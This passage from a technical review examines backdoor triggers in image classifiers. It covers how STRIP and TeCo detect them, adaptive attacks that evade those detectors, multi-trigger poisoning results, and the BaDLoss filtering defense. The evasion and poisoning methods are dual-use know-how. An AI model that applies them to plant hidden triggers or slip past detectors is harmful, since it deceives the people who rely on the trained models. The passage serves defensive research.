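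The more robust trigger was thus slightly harder to detect. The difference is small, and the BadNets score was so close to 1 that the test could hardly have shown easier detection. Still, the result shows that training against flips and padding gave the attacker little protection from STRIP.

The argument also fails to distinguish stability under flips from stability under overlays. A trigger survives a flip if it still activates the backdoor in its new position, and it survives an overlay if it still does so in its original position with another picture mixed in. The ordinary BadNets square almost always survives an overlay but does not survive a flip. An attacker can therefore add trigger locations without making predictions much more stable under overlays.

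In the same comparison, STRIP scored 0.475 against WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, which adds a different invisible pattern to each image. Both scores are about what guessing would give. An overlay probably disrupts such faint patterns, so the predictions vary as they do for clean images.

Salem and colleagues had exploited this weakness by making c-BaN's patterns fainter in training, and RobNet also evaded STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes another method for an attacker who controls retraining. After ordinary retraining, the entropies of triggered images clustered near zero. Extra terms in the training loss then made them match the entropies of clean images, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The method doesn't require the trigger to stay in one location, so an attacker with full control could plausibly combine it with training on moved triggers.

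Greater robustness should make a trigger harder for TeCo to detect. If a trigger survived all 15 corruptions at every level, each recorded number would be 6, the standard deviation would be 0, and TeCo would treat the image as clean, though STRIP would probably flag it. Liu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks against TeCo and concluded that uneven robustness is hard to avoid with existing triggers. They suspect it comes from training a network on clean and triggered images at once.

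### Several triggers in one dataset

A model can also contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger. This differs from having one trigger at several locations, because one trigger's position does not help another survive a flip. Studies of multiple triggers mainly test whether defenses can cope with many backdoors, and they provide little evidence about location.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, combined ten kinds of trigger, including a single pixel, a BadNets pattern, blended pictures, stripes and WaNet's warp. They added them to the training data in three ways:

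- In parallel attacks, each trigger had its own set of poisoned images.
- In sequential attacks, training continued with a new trigger after the network had learned the previous one.
- In hybrid attacks, several triggers appeared together in each poisoned image.

They also varied the labels, assigning all triggers to one class, giving each image the label of the next class in the list, or using a random label.

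In the parallel attacks on CIFAR-10, each trigger was in 1 percent of the training images. The average ASR over four network designs was 98.5 percent with one target class, 88.0 percent with next-class labels and 86.4 percent with random labels. When each trigger was in 0.02 percent of the images, these averages fell to 33.3, 3.0 and 23.3 percent. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 92.9 percent with all ten triggers, compared with an average of 93.1 percent for models with one trigger.

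Later triggers could erase earlier ones in the sequential attacks. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.9 to 41.0 percent after the network learned the BadNets pattern, and to 2.5 percent after it learned the next trigger.

A network trained on a trigger with several components can learn to respond partly to just one of them. In the hybrid attack, every poisoned image contained four patterns together. Yet by the end of training, one of them, an image filter called Nash, succeeded 52.9 percent of the time by itself, and another, WaNet's warp, succeeded 21.4 percent of the time. The four-corner trigger may behave similarly, but its parts are copies of one pattern, so the hybrid result is only suggestive.

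Li, He and colleagues then used 500 clean images to try to remove the backdoors from models with all ten triggers. The table gives the average ASR afterwards.

| Removal method | One target class | Next class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
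| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

No method removed all ten backdoors. The 49.3 percent figure is uncertain because the study's text gives 58.7 percent and the ten individual results average 48.7 percent. Four methods for detecting backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse, worked well with one target class but much worse with the other two labelling schemes, in which every class is a target. In preliminary tests, combining an unlearning step with a removal method reduced the ASR to 3 percent or less. The study included no input-level defenses.

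### Simultaneous poisoning and BaDLoss

In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider a training set collected from the internet, which several attackers may have poisoned independently. On CIFAR-10, they combined seven attacks that together altered about 8 percent of the images, with no more than one trigger in any image. The combined attacks lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by less than one point.

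They tested eight existing defenses against each of the seven attacks separately, then against all seven at once. The table also includes their proposed defense, BaDLoss.

| Defense | Average ASR, separate attacks | Average ASR, all at once | Clean accuracy, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
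| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 90.8% |
| Frequency Analysis | 9.9% | 75.3% | 91.0% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 90.7% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 91.0% |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 9.7% | 15.1% | 70.8% |
| Poisoned Sample Sensitivity | 82.0% | 75.4% | 89.9% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 88.4% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning and Poisoned Sample Sensitivity hardly worked even against separate attacks, and Frequency Analysis stopped those attacks only by reducing clean accuracy to about 33 percent. Combining the attacks most clearly weakened Neural Cleanse. On road signs, Neural Cleanse reduced the average ASR to 9.7 percent against separate attacks but had no effect against all of them together.

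BaDLoss filters the training data by how a network learns each image. It trains a network for 30 percent of the usual time and records every image's loss after each pass through the data. It then compares each image's sequence of losses with those of the 50 most similar images from a set of 250 known to be clean. It removes the 40 percent of training images whose sequences differ most and trains a new network on the rest. This can catch poisoned images that the network learns unusually quickly or unusually slowly.

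By removing so many images, BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points when all attacks were present. On road signs, it discarded 52.5 percent of the clean images in the rarest classes, compared with 25.5 percent in the most common ones. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 11.4 percent for the same setting. The difference is mainly due to one attack that succeeded far more often in that table. A user who receives a finished model cannot use BaDLoss.

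Alex and colleagues tested a BadNets-style attack that put a four-pixel checkerboard in the corner of 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels. The attacker controlled only the data, so the random flips and 4-pixel shifts in training were applied after stamping and could move the checkerboard. The attack still succeeded 92.9 percent of the time on its own. This shows that a mislabelled patch can survive ordinary augmentation, and makes it more likely that such a backdoor would also survive Flip, but the study did not test flipped inputs.

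Alex and colleagues also chose not to test several triggers in the same image. They expected the network to learn such images faster than images with one trigger, which would make them easy for BaDLoss to find. The same reasoning could apply to several copies of one trigger, but it is still a prediction. It also concerns poisoned training images, whereas Flip and STRIP process test images.
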